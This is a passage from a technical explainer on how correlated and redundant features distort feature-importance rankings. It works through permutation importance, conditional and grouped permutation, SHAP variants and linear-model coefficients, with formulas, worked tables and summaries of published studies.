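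In one set of simulations, the label was X1 + X2 + noise, and one of the other 98 features had a correlation of 0.8 with both inputs. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when all the real inputs rank above everything else. An ordinary forest scored 0.417 with both 500 and 5,000 rows, the same score as a ranking with the correlated feature first and the two real inputs second and third. With 5,000 rows, local sample weighting raised the score to 0.656 for continuous features and to 0.999 for features with three possible values. With 500 rows, it made no difference for the three-valued features. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed, with R² differing by at most 0.018.

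The weaker result for continuous features may come from the weights. For normal variables, the ideal weights have infinite variance once the correlation between a feature and its best prediction from the others reaches 0.5, so the cap always limits the correction. That correlation is 0.89 for R'. The method can't work for an exactly redundant R, because it would have to reweight rows in which R differs from (X1 + X2)/√2, and no such rows exist.

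## Reading permutation rankings

Unlike impurity importance, permutation importance needs only a finished model's predictions, so it works for any kind of model. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives the algorithm:

1. Compute the model's score on a data set, such as its R² or its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the values in column j and leave the other columns alone.
3. Compute the score again without retraining the model.
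4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. The importance of j is the original score minus the average score after shuffling.

If the model is evaluated with an error measure instead of a score, a feature's importance is the rise in error when the feature's values are shuffled. The rows can come from the training data or a held-out set. Held-out rows show which features help the model predict new cases, and a feature that matters only on the training rows is a sign of overfitting. Random forests have a built-in version that tests each tree on its "out-of-bag" rows, the rows left out of its resampled training set.

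Permutation importances can add up to more than the model's score, so they are not shares of its performance. In an example from the same guide, a linear model of diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356 on held-out rows, but the four features with clearly nonzero importance score 0.204, 0.176, 0.088 and 0.056, which adds up to 0.524.

### The formula for a linear model

A total like that is possible because shuffling a feature raises the model's error more than removing the feature's contribution would. Take a linear model with weights w1, …, wp that fits well, meaning its errors e are uncorrelated with every feature. Shuffling column j replaces each value Xj with a value Xj′ from an unrelated row.

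1. The error on a row changes from e to e + wj(Xj − Xj′).
2. The average of (Xj − Xj′)² is 2Var(Xj), since Xj and Xj′ are independent and each contributes a variance of Var(Xj).
3. Because e is uncorrelated with Xj and Xj′, the mean squared error rises by

2wj²Var(Xj).

Permuting feature j in a linear model raises the expected squared error by 2wj²Var(Xj). Half of this rise comes from losing the right value, since setting the whole column to its mean would raise the error by only wj²Var(Xj). The rest comes from inserting a wrong value. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the same result for a least-squares fit to a finite sample. Gregorutti and colleagues extend it to any sum of one-feature functions, where a feature's importance is twice the variance of its own term. Correlations between features don't appear in the formula, so they can affect the score only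 through the weights.

### One set of predictions, many rankings

In the running example, the predictors (1 − a)(X1 + X2) + a√2·R give the same output on every real row, whatever the value of a. The formula gives X1 and X2 an importance of 2(1 − a)² each, and R an importance of 4a².

| a | Weights on X1, X2, R | Importance of X1 and X2, each | Importance of R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
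| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1.414 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1, −1, 2.828 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

R ranks last in the first row and first in the others, although all four models have the same accuracy. Between a = 0 and a = 1, R ranks first once a exceeds 0.41. R's score also has no upper limit, because negative weights on X1 and X2 can offset a large positive weight on R. The ranking therefore depends on which of these equivalent models training produced, a question covered in the section on coefficients and gradients.

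scikit-learn warns about this in general terms: the score describes how important a feature is for a particular model, and says nothing about the feature's intrinsic predictive value. In the terms used here, permutation importance measures model reliance.

Replacing R with a noisy copy, R', removes the ambiguity. X1 + X2 is then the single best predictor, so a linear model trained on enough rows gives X1, X2 and R' permutation importance scores of 2, 2 and 0, which puts R' level with the noise feature N. The same measure applied to a random forest can put R' near the top, because the early splits in the trees use R'.

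### Dilution

When several features share a signal, a model can spread its weight over them. The formula squares the weight, so each feature's importance falls by a larger proportion than its weight does. If a model divides one feature's weight equally between two exact copies, each copy has half the weight and a quarter of the importance, and their combined importance is half that of the original feature.

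Gregorutti and colleagues worked out the general case for p jointly normal features of variance 1. Every pair has correlation c, and every feature has covariance τ with the label. By symmetry the best weights are all equal to some w. The covariance of one feature with the label is then w(1 + (p − 1)c), which must equal τ. Solving for w gives

importance of each feature = 2(τ / (1 − c + pc))².

The table uses τ = 0.7, c = 0.5 and a label of variance 1.

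| Features in the group | Importance of each | Variance the group explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 62 | 0.001 | 96% |

As the group grows, the label becomes easier to predict, but each feature looks less important. Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests on simulated data with these settings and 2 to 62 features, and the measured importances followed the formula.

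Dilution can also make a redundant combination rank above its sources. The third row of the table is almost the same as the earlier case of five noisy readings of one quantity. Suppose a model puts half its weight on the five readings, split equally, and half on their average. The average then scores 15 times as much as any single reading, because each reading has only a fifth of the average's weight and the readings correlate with each other. If the five sources were independent, the ratio would be 5.

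Weaker features that are independent can outrank stronger ones that are correlated with each other. In one simulation, two features each had a covariance of 0.7 with the label and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each had a covariance of 0.6 with the label. The formula for permutation importance gives 0.27 for each of the correlated pair and 0.72 for each of the other four. Removing one of the pair raises the other to 0.98, which ranks it first.

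It is risky to drop every feature below an importance threshold in one step. According to the documentation of ELI5, a Python library for inspecting models, this can remove a whole group of correlated features, however useful the group is. Recursive feature elimination avoids the problem by dropping the weakest feature, then retraining the model and recomputing the importances before dropping the next one. In a simulation with 200 features and only slight correlation, Gregorutti and colleagues found that two-feature models chosen this way had an average validation error of 0.042, compared with 0.23 when they kept using the initial ranking.

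### No important features at 97% accuracy

scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* shows how far dilution can go on real data. A random forest of 100 trees classifies the tumours in the Wisconsin breast cancer data with 97% accuracy on test rows. On the training rows, shuffling any one of the 30 features lowers accuracy by at most 0.012. On the test rows, the drops look like chance. Some of the features must matter, but the ranking gives no sign of which.

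The choice of score probably contributes too. As Gregorutti and colleagues note for classification, shuffling a feature affects the error rate only when it changes the predicted class. If a forest's vote for the right class falls from 95% to 70%, accuracy stays the same, but a score based on predicted probabilities would change.

The scikit-learn example then groups the features by their rank correlations, keeps one from each group and trains a new forest. The new forest is still 97% accurate, but individual features now have visible importance. The code keeps whichever column comes first in each group, so a high score reflects the importance of the group, not of that particular column.

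Comparing features in pairs can miss linear combinations. For example, the sum of five independent, equally weighted sources has a correlation of only 0.45 with each source, and the sources are uncorrelated with each other. A correlation threshold set to detect near-copies would miss the sum, even though it is exactly redundant. Regressing each feature on all the others would reveal the redundancy, with an R² of 1.

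### Inflation

Redundancy can also raise scores, and one way it does so follows from the definition of permutation importance. In the earlier suppressor example, X1 = S + D, X2 = D, and the best predictor of the signal S is X1 − X2. X1 and X2 have variances of 5 and 4 and score twice that, 10 and 8, while S has a variance of only 1. The model is exactly right, but both scores are high because shuffling either column stops D from cancelling.

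Gregorutti and colleagues find the same pattern for negatively correlated features. With two features and c = −0.5, the formula gives each of them four times the importance it would have at c = 0.

Model errors can also inflate a feature's permutation importance. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) gives an example from telescopes that photograph the flashes made by gamma rays and cosmic rays in the atmosphere. One feature, DENS, is the logarithm of an image's SIZE divided by its WIDTH times its LENGTH. Shuffling DENS alone creates images whose density contradicts their size and shape. The model has never seen such images, so it may predict poorly on them for reasons that don't apply to real images.

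In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) measured this effect on a label with a known linear formula. Each of the ten features was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the first five had a coefficient of 1. Only x1 and x2 were correlated, with a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows. By the formula above, x1 and x2 should tie with x3, x4 and x5. They did in the linear models, but forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Without the correlation, all three kinds of model gave the correct order.

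A smaller experiment shows what goes wrong in a forest. The label was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 had no effect but correlated with x1 at 0.9. Shuffling can give a high x2 to a row where both features were low. No training rows have a low x1 and a high x2, so each tree predicts from a leaf whose training rows lie elsewhere. In some trees those rows are low in both features, but in others they are high in both, which raises the prediction. The forest's output therefore changes with x2, even though the label doesn't. Neural networks instead give predictions that vary more between training runs as the inputs move away from the training data.

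More data only partly corrects the ranking. Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so the pair should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5, but in small samples it still tended to rank above them. As the sample grew, the error disappeared for weak correlations but only shrank for strong ones, where the pair still ranked too high at 5,000 rows.

Exact redundancy is the extreme case, because shuffling R makes almost every row impossible. The four models in the running example make the same predictions on all possible rows, so their scores differ only because of their predictions on impossible ones.

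### Shuffling among similar rows

Conditional permutation is meant to avoid impossible rows by swapping a feature's values only between rows that are alike in the other features. Strobl and colleagues introduced it for random forests in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, where it is applied to each tree separately.

1. Choose the features to hold steady. In their simulation, these were all features that had a correlation of at least 0.2 with feature j.
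2. Collect every threshold at which the tree splits on those features, and extend each one across the whole table. Together they form a grid of cells.
3. Shuffle feature j among the out-of-bag rows within each cell.
4. Record the rise in error, and average it over all trees.

Ordinary shuffling breaks feature j's links with both the label and the other features, so a positive score can come from breaking either. Shuffling within cells leaves the links with other features mostly intact, so a positive score should mean that feature j carries information about the label that the other features don't.

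For a well-fitted linear model with perfect conditioning, Hooker and colleagues prove that the importance becomes

2wj²Var(Xj | the other features),

where the variance is what remains once the other features are known. In the table with R', X1 and X2 score 0.667 each and R' scores 0. These are exactly twice their conditional importances.

An exactly redundant feature has no variance left once its sources are known. Rows with the same X1 and X2 also have the same R, so exchanging R values among them changes nothing, and R's conditional score is 0 in all four models. This score therefore no longer depends on which equivalent model someone trained. But X1 and X2 also score 0 in the same table, for the same reason.

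In practice, cells are wide enough to contain rows with different values of X1 + X2, so R keeps some of its score. For the model √2·R, the ordinary score is 4. If the grid divides X1 and X2 into the same number of intervals, using the best cut points, the conditional score falls as follows.

| Cells in the grid | Conditional score of R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 0.14 |

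The case in the first row is a risk for forests because the grid comes from the tree's own splits on X1 and X2, and a tree that relies on R hardly ever splits on them. If it never does, all the data fall into one cell and conditional permutation is the same as ordinary permutation. A grid can also be too fine. When most cells contain a single row of data, few values move and every score is close to zero. The R package permimp, a newer implementation, lets the user adjust how readily the procedure adds a feature to the grid.

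Coarse cells may also explain why, in a simulation with twelve features, the correlated x1 and x2 had almost the same conditional scores as the independent x5 and x6. Strobl and colleagues, who ran the simulation, regarded this as the true pattern because all four coefficients are equally large. With perfect conditioning, however, x1 would score about an eighth as much as x5, which is the ratio of their conditional importances.

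A regression can replace the grid. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a version that predicts feature j from the other features, then adds a prediction error taken from another row. R's prediction errors are all zero, so its score is exactly zero whatever splits the forest uses. The method assumes that the errors are independent of the other features, which holds for normal variables but not in general. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that with two uniformly distributed features correlated at 0.95, some of the new values fall outside the possible range. They fix this by converting each feature to a normal scale, swapping the errors on that scale and converting back.

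### How much the two versions disagree

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, compared ordinary and conditional permutation on forests trained on 500 rows. The label was the sum of eight features plus noise. Six of these features formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 inside each block, and the other two were independent. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

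According to the formulas, ordinary permutation of the true function would give all eight features a score of 2. The low rank of the independent features therefore came from the forest, not from the definition of the score. Conditional permutation should give the independent features a score of 2 and the others 0.71, so that ranking was correct for the quantity it targets.

Foote and Krizanc also test for extrapolation without conditional permutation. They add a random column before training. After each shuffle, they measure how far every altered row lies from the training rows that share its leaves, and compare this with the distance after shuffling the random column. In a simulation with one correlated pair, the test flagged both correlated features, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. The test loses power as the number of features grows, because distances between rows become similar when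 a table has many columns.

In real data, the choice between ordinary and conditional permutation can change which features someone keeps. Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest, which under squared error estimates the same quantity as conditional permutation. Season and month presumably hold much of the same information as temperature. Someone who selected features with the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

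*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* disputes the conditional target, arguing that underrating correlated features is as bad as extrapolating, especially if someone may later control those features separately. Its own measure avoids extrapolation by using small changes that stay close to real rows. For a linear model, this measure gives wj²Var(Xj), half the ordinary score, so R's score would still range from 0 to 8 across the four equivalent models.

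### Shuffling a group together

Another solution is to score connected features as one unit. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, shuffle all columns of a group with the same permutation, so that values from one row move together. The group stays consistent inside, and only its links with the label and the remaining features break. If the group contributes a separate term f to the prediction, its importance is 2Var(f). For a linear model with weights w on the group's features, this is

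2wᵀΣw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of those features.

Shuffling X1, X2 and R together gives an importance of 4 for each of the four models, because the three features always contribute X1 + X2, which has variance 2. The individual scores add up to 4, 2, 4 and 20, so their sum can't replace the group score. Grouping also reverses dilution. In the example with correlated features, the group's importance rises from 0.98 with one feature to 1.78 with ten, while each feature's own score falls to 0.03.

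The group has to include every feature that shares the signal. Shuffling X1 and X2 together but leaving R in place gives the first three models scores of 4, 1 and 0, which brings back the ambiguity. Known formulas are the safest guide to grouping. For example, a formula links DENS to SIZE, WIDTH and LENGTH, so the four belong together. Where no formula is available, regressing each feature on the others can show which ones belong together.

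When groups differ in size, Gregorutti and colleagues suggest dividing each group's score by its number of features, so that a small group ranks above a larger one with the same importance. This is useful for someone who wants few columns, but it is misleading for comparing how much information groups carry. Adding R to the group of X1 and X2, for example, would lower its score from 2 to 1.33 without changing the information the group carries about Y.

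*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) recommends grouped permutation when the groups are nearly uncorrelated with each other, because it takes less computation than retraining. If the groups are correlated, shuffling one of them still creates unrealistic rows, so retraining without the group is safer.

### When the redundant feature comes first

If feature R leads a permutation ranking on held-out rows, the fitted model's predictions depend heavily on R while the other columns stay fixed. This helps whoever maintains the model, because a fault in column R would make its predictions much worse. The ranking doesn't show that R contains information the other columns lack, or that the next model trained on the same data will use R at all.

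The grouped score shows whether a high rank reflects real signal. In the example by Ewald and colleagues, a model subtracts one copy of a useless feature from the other, and each copy scores 2 but the pair scores 0. For X1, X2 and R, the group scores 4, so the signal is real. If the individual scores add up to far more than the group's score, such as 20 against 4, large weights are cancelling or the model is extrapolating.

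When R' ranks first, the model's accuracy is worth checking too. A linear model that used only R' would give it a permutation importance of 3.2, the highest in the table, but would explain only 64% of the label's variance when 80% is possible. A model that relies on R' this much misses some of the information in X1 and X2. A linear model that used only the exact R could reach the full 80%, so accuracy can't show whether a model uses R or its sources.

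A low rank is equally weak evidence. R has a score of 0 in the model X1 + X2, yet it is still the best choice if only one feature can be measured.

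## Reading SHAP and other Shapley-value rankings

Permutation importance gives each feature one score across the whole dataset. SHAP starts from a single prediction, so it can help explain why a model rejected a particular loan application.

### From one prediction to a ranking

SHAP divides among the features the difference between the model's prediction for one row and its average prediction. Like Shapley importance, it averages each feature's contribution over the orders in which features can enter, but Shapley importance divides explained variance instead.

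1. Start with none of the row's values known. The expected prediction is then the model's average.
2. Reveal the values one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected prediction.
3. Repeat this for every possible order. A feature's SHAP value is its average change.

A row's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. Some are negative, so a ranking usually averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over many rows.

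*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple formula for the most common version of SHAP on a linear model. Feature j gets wj(xj − μj), its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. The model from the running example has weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707 on X1, X2 and R. For a row with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, and so R = 2.12, the prediction is 3. The average prediction is 0, and the SHAP values are 0.5 for X1, 1 for X2 and 1.5 for R.

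The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or 0.80. The mean absolute SHAP values are therefore 0.40 for X1, 0.40 for X2 and 0.56 for R, which puts R first. For a linear model with normal features, permutation importance is exactly π times the square of the mean absolute SHAP value, so the two methods always give the same order.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

Step 2 needs a prediction when some features are still unknown, and the model can't run without them. There are two common ways to fill them in. If S is the set of known features, x the row and f the model, the expected prediction is

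- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which takes the unknown values from random rows, whatever the known values are
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which takes them only from rows that match the known values.

Interventional Shapley values, which some papers call "marginal", break the dependence between features, so they give credit only to features that the model uses. Conditional Shapley values, which some papers call "observational", keep the dependence and can also credit a feature the model doesn't use.

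*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between interventional and conditional SHAP with two yes/no features, X1 and X2, that are always equal, and a model that outputs X1. When both features are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Interventional SHAP gives all 0.5 to X1. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature, because whichever one is learned first reveals the prediction.

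The four equivalent models from the permutation section, which predict (1 − a)(X1 + X2) + a√2·R, show how this affects a ranking. The scores are mean absolute SHAP values.

| a | Interventional: X1 and X2, each | Interventional: R | Conditional: X1 and X2, each | Conditional: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
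| 2 | 0.80 | 2.26 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The conditional scores are the same for all four models, because the models give the same predictions on every row that can occur and conditional SHAP uses only such rows. Conditional SHAP ranks R first even at a = 0, where the model does not use R. The interventional scores change with the weights.

Adding up the SHAP values of X1, X2 and R within each row, before taking absolute values, removes the disagreement. The sum is always X1 + X2, so the group scores 1.13 in all eight cases. Adding the three features' final scores doesn't remove it. At a = 2 the interventional scores total 3.85, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative SHAP values in the same row from cancelling.

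Conditional SHAP is harder to compute because, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, the distribution of the missing features given the known ones is usually unknown. The software has to approximate it for each set of known features, and twenty features have over a million such sets.

Using the training rows directly can fail completely. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a row whose value in every column is unique. Whichever feature enters first, the only matching row is the row itself, so that feature gets all the credit. Since each feature enters first equally often, they all get the same SHAP value. Accepting rows with similar values helps, but the results then depend on how similar the values have to be.

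### A feature the model ignores

With R' in the table, the best predictor is X1 + X2. For this model, interventional SHAP assigns zero to R' and 0.80 each to X1 and X2.

SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides a model's predictive performance, rather than its predictions, among the features. For each set of known features, the conditional version averages the model's prediction over the unknown ones and measures how much lower the squared error is than that of a constant guess, without training new models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen point out that its scores approach population Shapley importance as the model approaches the best predictor. For the model X1 + X2, the scores therefore equal the values calculated earlier, 0.756 for R' and 0.622 for each source out of a total of 2, so R' ranks first even though the model doesn't use it.

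The averaging method also affects the ranking. For the same model, the mean absolute conditional SHAP values are 0.53 for X1 and X2 and 0.51 for R', which reverses the order. If X1 = 1 and X2 = −2, the label is about −1, but X1 gets positive credit, which pushes the prediction the wrong way. Averaging absolute values counts that credit in full, while SAGE subtracts it. R' follows the sum, so it pushes the wrong way less often. Two rankings both called "conditional Shapley" can therefore disagree about R' even with unlimited data.

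### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since 2019 about which version is right. Janzing and colleagues make a causal case for the interventional one. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find out what one input does, we can set it without changing the others. The expected output is then exactly the interventional v(S), so we don't need to know how the real features affect each other. They therefore warn against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

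Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view from an axiom they call Dummy, under which a feature that never changes the model's output should get no credit. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, but conditional SHAP also credited the other seven. In a fairness audit, this could lead the auditor to think a model uses a feature its designers deliberately left out.

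Chen and colleagues reply that an auditor may want this information, since a model can depend on an excluded feature through others that correlate with it. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional SHAP gave it no credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the shares of the other features. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find input features that stand in for an excluded one.

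The main complaint about interventional SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible rows. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland objected that this can give highly correlated features implausibly large credits. In the last row of the table, for example, R's score of 2.26 is twice the average absolute prediction. A defender of interventional SHAP could answer that the score is accurate, because that model multiplies R by 2.83 and any error in column R would pass into the predictions at that rate. This answer works less well for a forest, whose output on impossible rows depends partly on accidents of training.

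Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the use, and they tested one case for each side. In the first, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. That result was guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the model's output (here, the log odds of default) from setting that feature to its mean. The test confirms that the method works as its formula implies, but it can't show that applicants could make those changes.

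The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random, summed their values and added noise to make a label, then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking because it gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. Interventional SHAP did about as well when applied to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Training the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

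I would not extend the gene result to tables that contain combinations.

 

Credit spreads the same way in the running example, so R ranks above X1 and X2, even though R is in neither the usual formula for the label nor the model at a = 0.

Both versions agree when the features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors. The ranking then depends on which factors are chosen. Replacing R with (X1 + X2)/√2 turns all four models into X1 + X2, and X1 and X2 then score 0.80 each under both versions. But R and D = (X1 − X2)/√2 are also independent, and in terms of those two, the same models become √2·R, so R gets all the credit.

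### What tree SHAP computes

Most SHAP rankings of forests and boosted trees come from tree SHAP, a fast algorithm with two variants. The interventional variant fills in unknown features from a background data set. The path-dependent variant instead follows both branches at a split on an unknown feature and weights them by the number of training rows that went down each branch.

| Software and setting | Variant |
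|---|---|
| SHAP's TreeExplainer with background data | interventional, unless the user asks for *tree_path_dependent* |
| SHAP's TreeExplainer without background data | path-dependent |
| shapiq's TreeExplainer by default | path-dependent |
| KernelSHAP, for any model | interventional in effect |

According to its current documentation, the Python library SHAP sets *feature_perturbation* to "auto" and uses no background data by default. Under the rule in the table, which comes from an older version of the documentation, a call that passes only the model therefore produces path-dependent values. Another library, shapiq, also produces path-dependent values by default. KernelSHAP was meant to estimate conditional values, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that it produces interventional values instead because it assumes independent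 features.

The path-dependent variant was also meant to estimate conditional values, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows that its values are neither conditional nor interventional and depend on how the trees are built. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees with identical predictions, where the same feature gets positive credit in one and negative in the other.

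Neither variant gives any credit to a feature that no tree splits on. If a large tree uses only R, both give about 1.13 to R and zero to each source, while true conditional SHAP gives 0.56 to R and 0.40 to each source. A path-dependent ranking therefore can't reveal proxies that the model doesn't use.

### Adding exact copies

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, September 2026) tests how duplicate columns affect SHAP credit. It first proves that if m columns hold the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each column 1/m of the credit. Whichever column enters first reveals the prediction and gets all the credit, and each column is first in 1/m of the orders. The column that the model uses therefore loses a share of 1 − 1/m, which is half when there is one copy.

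They also prove that an unused proxy's credit can change sign. If a model outputs feature B and ignores feature A, and both are standard normal with correlation ρ, then A gets a credit of ρr/2 when its value is r. When r is 2, the credit is 0.5 if ρ is 0.5 and −0.5 if ρ is −0.5. The same file could therefore get opposite explanations from the same detector, depending on which collection of files supplied the correlations.

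The researchers used EMBER-2018, a data set of features from Windows programs, and two boosted-tree detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost, which both had an AUC of 0.990. The table shows how much credit the original features lost after the researchers added exact copies of them.

| Measurement | Loss of original credit |
|---|---|
| Prediction for one copy per feature | 50% |
| LightGBM, 20 features with one copy each | 49.5% |
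| LightGBM, up to 100 added copies | mean 44.6%, median 44.3% |
| XGBoost, up to 100 added copies | mean 37.9%, median 28.9% |

Accuracy didn't change. LightGBM's credit losses settled between 40% and 50% as the number of copies grew. XGBoost's results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and a few gaining some.

The match at 49.5% is weaker support for the proof than it looks. For 100 copies of a feature, the formula predicts a 99% loss, and LightGBM's average loss never came close to that. Mohseni and colleagues explain that trees split on only a few of the copies, so the model behaves as if there were two. But a tree can split on a copy only if the copy was in the training table. That explanation implies that the detectors were not fixed, although the study describes them as fixed, and that the lost credit reflects both how each algorithm selected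 among identical columns and how SHAP divided the result. The practical warning still holds, because adding duplicate columns and retraining can halve a feature's SHAP score without making the feature less informative.

### Scoring only what a feature adds

One response to shared credit is to leave it out of the score. In October 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, proposed comparing each feature with a small group of neighbours, the features most strongly related to it. Let U be the information about the model's output that the feature adds once its neighbours are known, and J the information that the feature and its neighbours hold together. The score is

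MCIR = 2U/(U + J),

which runs from 0, when the neighbours make the feature redundant, to 1, when the neighbours know nothing useful.

The formula gives X1 and X2 0.48 each and R' 0 for the label Y in the running example, with the other two features as each feature's neighbours. With the exact R instead of R', all three score 0. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that two exact duplicate columns both drop to zero when each is the other's neighbour.

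They compared MCIR with other methods on simulated household electricity data, which had four real drivers, correlated proxies and noise features. LOCO measures how much the error rises when a feature is removed and the model is retrained.

| Method | Share of credit given to proxies | Real drivers found in the top four | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 1.3% | 83% | 0.07 |
| LOCO | 0.9% | 78% | 1.8 |
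| Shapley effects | 66.1% | 38% | 14.3 |

MCIR did about as well as LOCO in a twenty-fifth of the time. Shapley effects are supposed to share credit with proxies, so the 66% is not an error in itself. Removing top-ranked features reduced the model's performance slightly faster with the Shapley ranking than with MCIR's. But some of the estimated Shapley effects were negative, which the true values can't be, so estimation error also affected the Shapley row.

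In another test, they added up to 40 near-copies of the strongest driver and checked whether the four real drivers kept their order. With ten or more copies, MCIR's order changed less than that of plain mutual information. That comparison is hard to interpret because new columns can't change the mutual information between an old feature and a fixed output, so the baseline's instability must come from something else, such as a changed model or estimation error. Results on real data were mixed, and the top-ten lists from two ways of estimating MCIR shared only 40% of their combined features.

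The choice of neighbours is a bigger problem for linear combinations. By default, only features with a correlation of at least 0.60 count as neighbours. Like the correlation threshold for grouping features, this misses the link between a sum and its five independent, equally weighted sources, so in a table with just these six columns no feature has any neighbours. A feature without neighbours gets the highest possible score, 1, if it has any information. The sum and its sources would therefore all score 1, although the sum is exactly redundant.

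### Redundant pairs in time series

Removing shared credit can also hide a signal that matters. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, October 2026) examines this in forecasting models, which read several past values of each feature. It treats every past value as a separate player and divides the reduction in squared error among them. It replaces absent values with the training mean, which approximates the interventional approach.

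In their main test, two features were equally noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. The researchers measured how much worse the forecasts became without either copy, and what percentage of that difference each method attributed to the pair. The comparison method hid one value at a time from the same model, without retraining it.

| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | One at a time |
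|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

The 50% in the first row reflects the same dilution as in permutation importance. When a model averages two near-copies, hiding one causes only a quarter of the squared error caused by hiding both. A Shapley method also counts the effect of restoring one copy while the other is still hidden, which removes three quarters of the error. The average of the two cases is one half for each copy, so the pair gets 100%. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied too much between runs to tell the methods apart.

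The result depends on what counts as a player. When Zhao and colleagues treated each feature's whole history as one player and computed the Shapley values exactly, the pair of near-copies got 347% of its joint value. They suggest that hiding one feature's whole history while its near-copy stays visible creates very unrealistic inputs. Shapley values must sum to the total value across all players, but the values for a pair need not sum to that pair's joint value.

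They also tested the rankings by deleting the top-ranked values first, on three real data sets with three kinds of model and three training runs each. When they replaced deleted values with the mean, forecasts deteriorated faster under TempShap's ranking than under the one-at-a-time ranking in 26 of 27 runs. When they replaced them with values predicted from the remaining inputs, this happened in only 11 of 27. The first test favours TempShap because TempShap also fills gaps with the mean. In the second, the remaining inputs can partly restore a deleted redundant value, so deleting such values first affects the forecast less.

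## Reading coefficients and gradients

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When one feature is exactly redundant, the data only partly determine the weights and the training procedure determines the rest, so ranking features by weight can partly reflect how the model was trained.

The equivalent models from the permutation section have weights 1 − a, 1 − a and a√2 on X1, X2 and R, and they predict equally well for any a. More data can't determine a, because every new row also satisfies R = (X1 + X2)/√2.

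Some statistical programs drop any column that depends on earlier ones. If the columns are in the order X1, X2, R, the program drops R. If R comes first, it gets a weight of 1.41, X1 gets a weight of zero, and the program drops X2.

A little noise in the redundant column makes the best weights unique, but they are still hard to estimate. The column's best weight is 0, but with 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 0.0001, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2, so the column's rank depends on chance.

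### How training settles on one answer

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the mean squared error, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. For the equivalent models, the sum of squares is

2(1 − a)² + 2a².

The sum of squared weights is smallest at a = 0.5, where the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707. This minimum-norm solution ranks R first. Its sum of squares is 1, compared with 2 for either the model that uses only X1 and X2 or the model that uses only R. Ridge multiplies all three weights by 2/(2 + λ), so R's weight is 1.41 times X1's at any penalty λ, and the weights approach the minimum-norm solution as λ gets smaller.

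Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, reaches the same solution without a penalty if all the weights start at zero.

1. Each step changes the weights by a sum of multiples of the data rows.
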